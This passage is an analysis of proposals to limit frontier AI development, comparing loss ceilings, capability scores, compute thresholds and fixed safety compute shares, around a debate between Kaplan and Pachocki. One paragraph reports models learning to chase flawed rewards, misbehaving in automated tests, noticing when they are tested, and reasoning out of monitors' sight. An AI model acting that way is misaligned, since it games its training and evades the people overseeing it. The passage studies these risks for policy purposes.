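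Kaplan's clearest examples come from 2024 and early 2025, when companies were making large gains from reinforcement learning. His more recent data are more favorable to Pachocki's view. 机器之心 lists loss and capability for seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except for one neighboring pair. Loss may therefore be a reasonable guide while nobody has a reason to manipulate it. A binding limit would give companies a reason to do so, and would push them toward training that loss doesn't measure.

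Kaplan thinks that would be dangerous. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, and a mistake in one reward can teach a model to chase scores. Among four Claude models that went through this later training together, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at noticing when it was being tested. He also accepts OpenAI's worry that stronger pretraining lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

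Kaplan also thinks a company could cheat on loss without losing much revenue, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a low capability score, though, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. This seems right for released models, but a company could keep its best model internal and test it halfheartedly, so auditors would need to run the capability tests themselves.

The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses gains from written reasoning, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan wants to add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. A company would find it hard to manipulate all of these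 at once, but it could point to whichever measure it still passed unless the agreement specified which one took priority.

### Better algorithms and fewer chips

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. California's SB 53 starts to apply at that level. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that level in one training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now.

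This is a serious problem for promises that limit the size of a training run. It matters less for a cap on all capability research, because companies use large amounts of compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan himself says compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. But a company under a cap would keep the methods it already has, so capability could keep growing for some time.

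### In defense of a fixed share

A fixed share looks crude beside these alternatives, but some of them require knowledge that nobody has yet. A government that sets a threshold must decide in advance which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. If it sets a ceiling on loss instead, it must guess which abilities will appear below 0.70. A company can promise 20 percent of its compute to safety and start next month without settling either question.

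A share is also easy to publish and compare. If two companies reported safety shares of 6 and 12 percent under the same definitions, the public could understand the difference. Model losses are harder to compare. OpenAI's best internal model has a loss of around 0.73 on the company's own code, while Anthropic's figure is 0.225 on different data, so we can't tell from these numbers which model is better. Anthropic chose compute allocation as one of three measurements to show outsiders how AI development is going.

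The same share can mean very different amounts of compute, though. Ten percent of a million chips is 100,000, while ten percent of 50,000 is 5,000. A share is a better measure of a company's priorities than of how much safety research it can do. A small company might reasonably argue that it should owe less, or that it needs a larger share to get anything done.

The other advantage of a fixed share is that it gives the safety team more chips as the company's fleet grows, whereas a fixed number of chips would become a smaller part of the fleet. That should help if safety researchers have to study larger models and more AI agents each year. Gan's main model leaves out this benefit because it makes safety learning depend on the share, not the number of chips. In a variant where more chips do speed up safety research, there is less reason to devote compute to safety early, and a constant share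 looks better.

A growing budget could also be wasteful. A team that was short of ideas with 10,000 chips may not know what to do with 40,000, and a company bound to a percentage would still have to use them all. It could avoid the waste by letting outside researchers use the surplus.

A company can promise a fixed share for a limited time. Gan's second-best plan in the table amounts to a quarter of the lab's compute for one year, followed by 5 percent. A company could promise only the first year's share and decide on the next one when it knew more. Rivals would have one number to check and would see most of the safety work within the year. If they also wanted the company to slow down, they could ask it to promise a cap on capability research for the same year.
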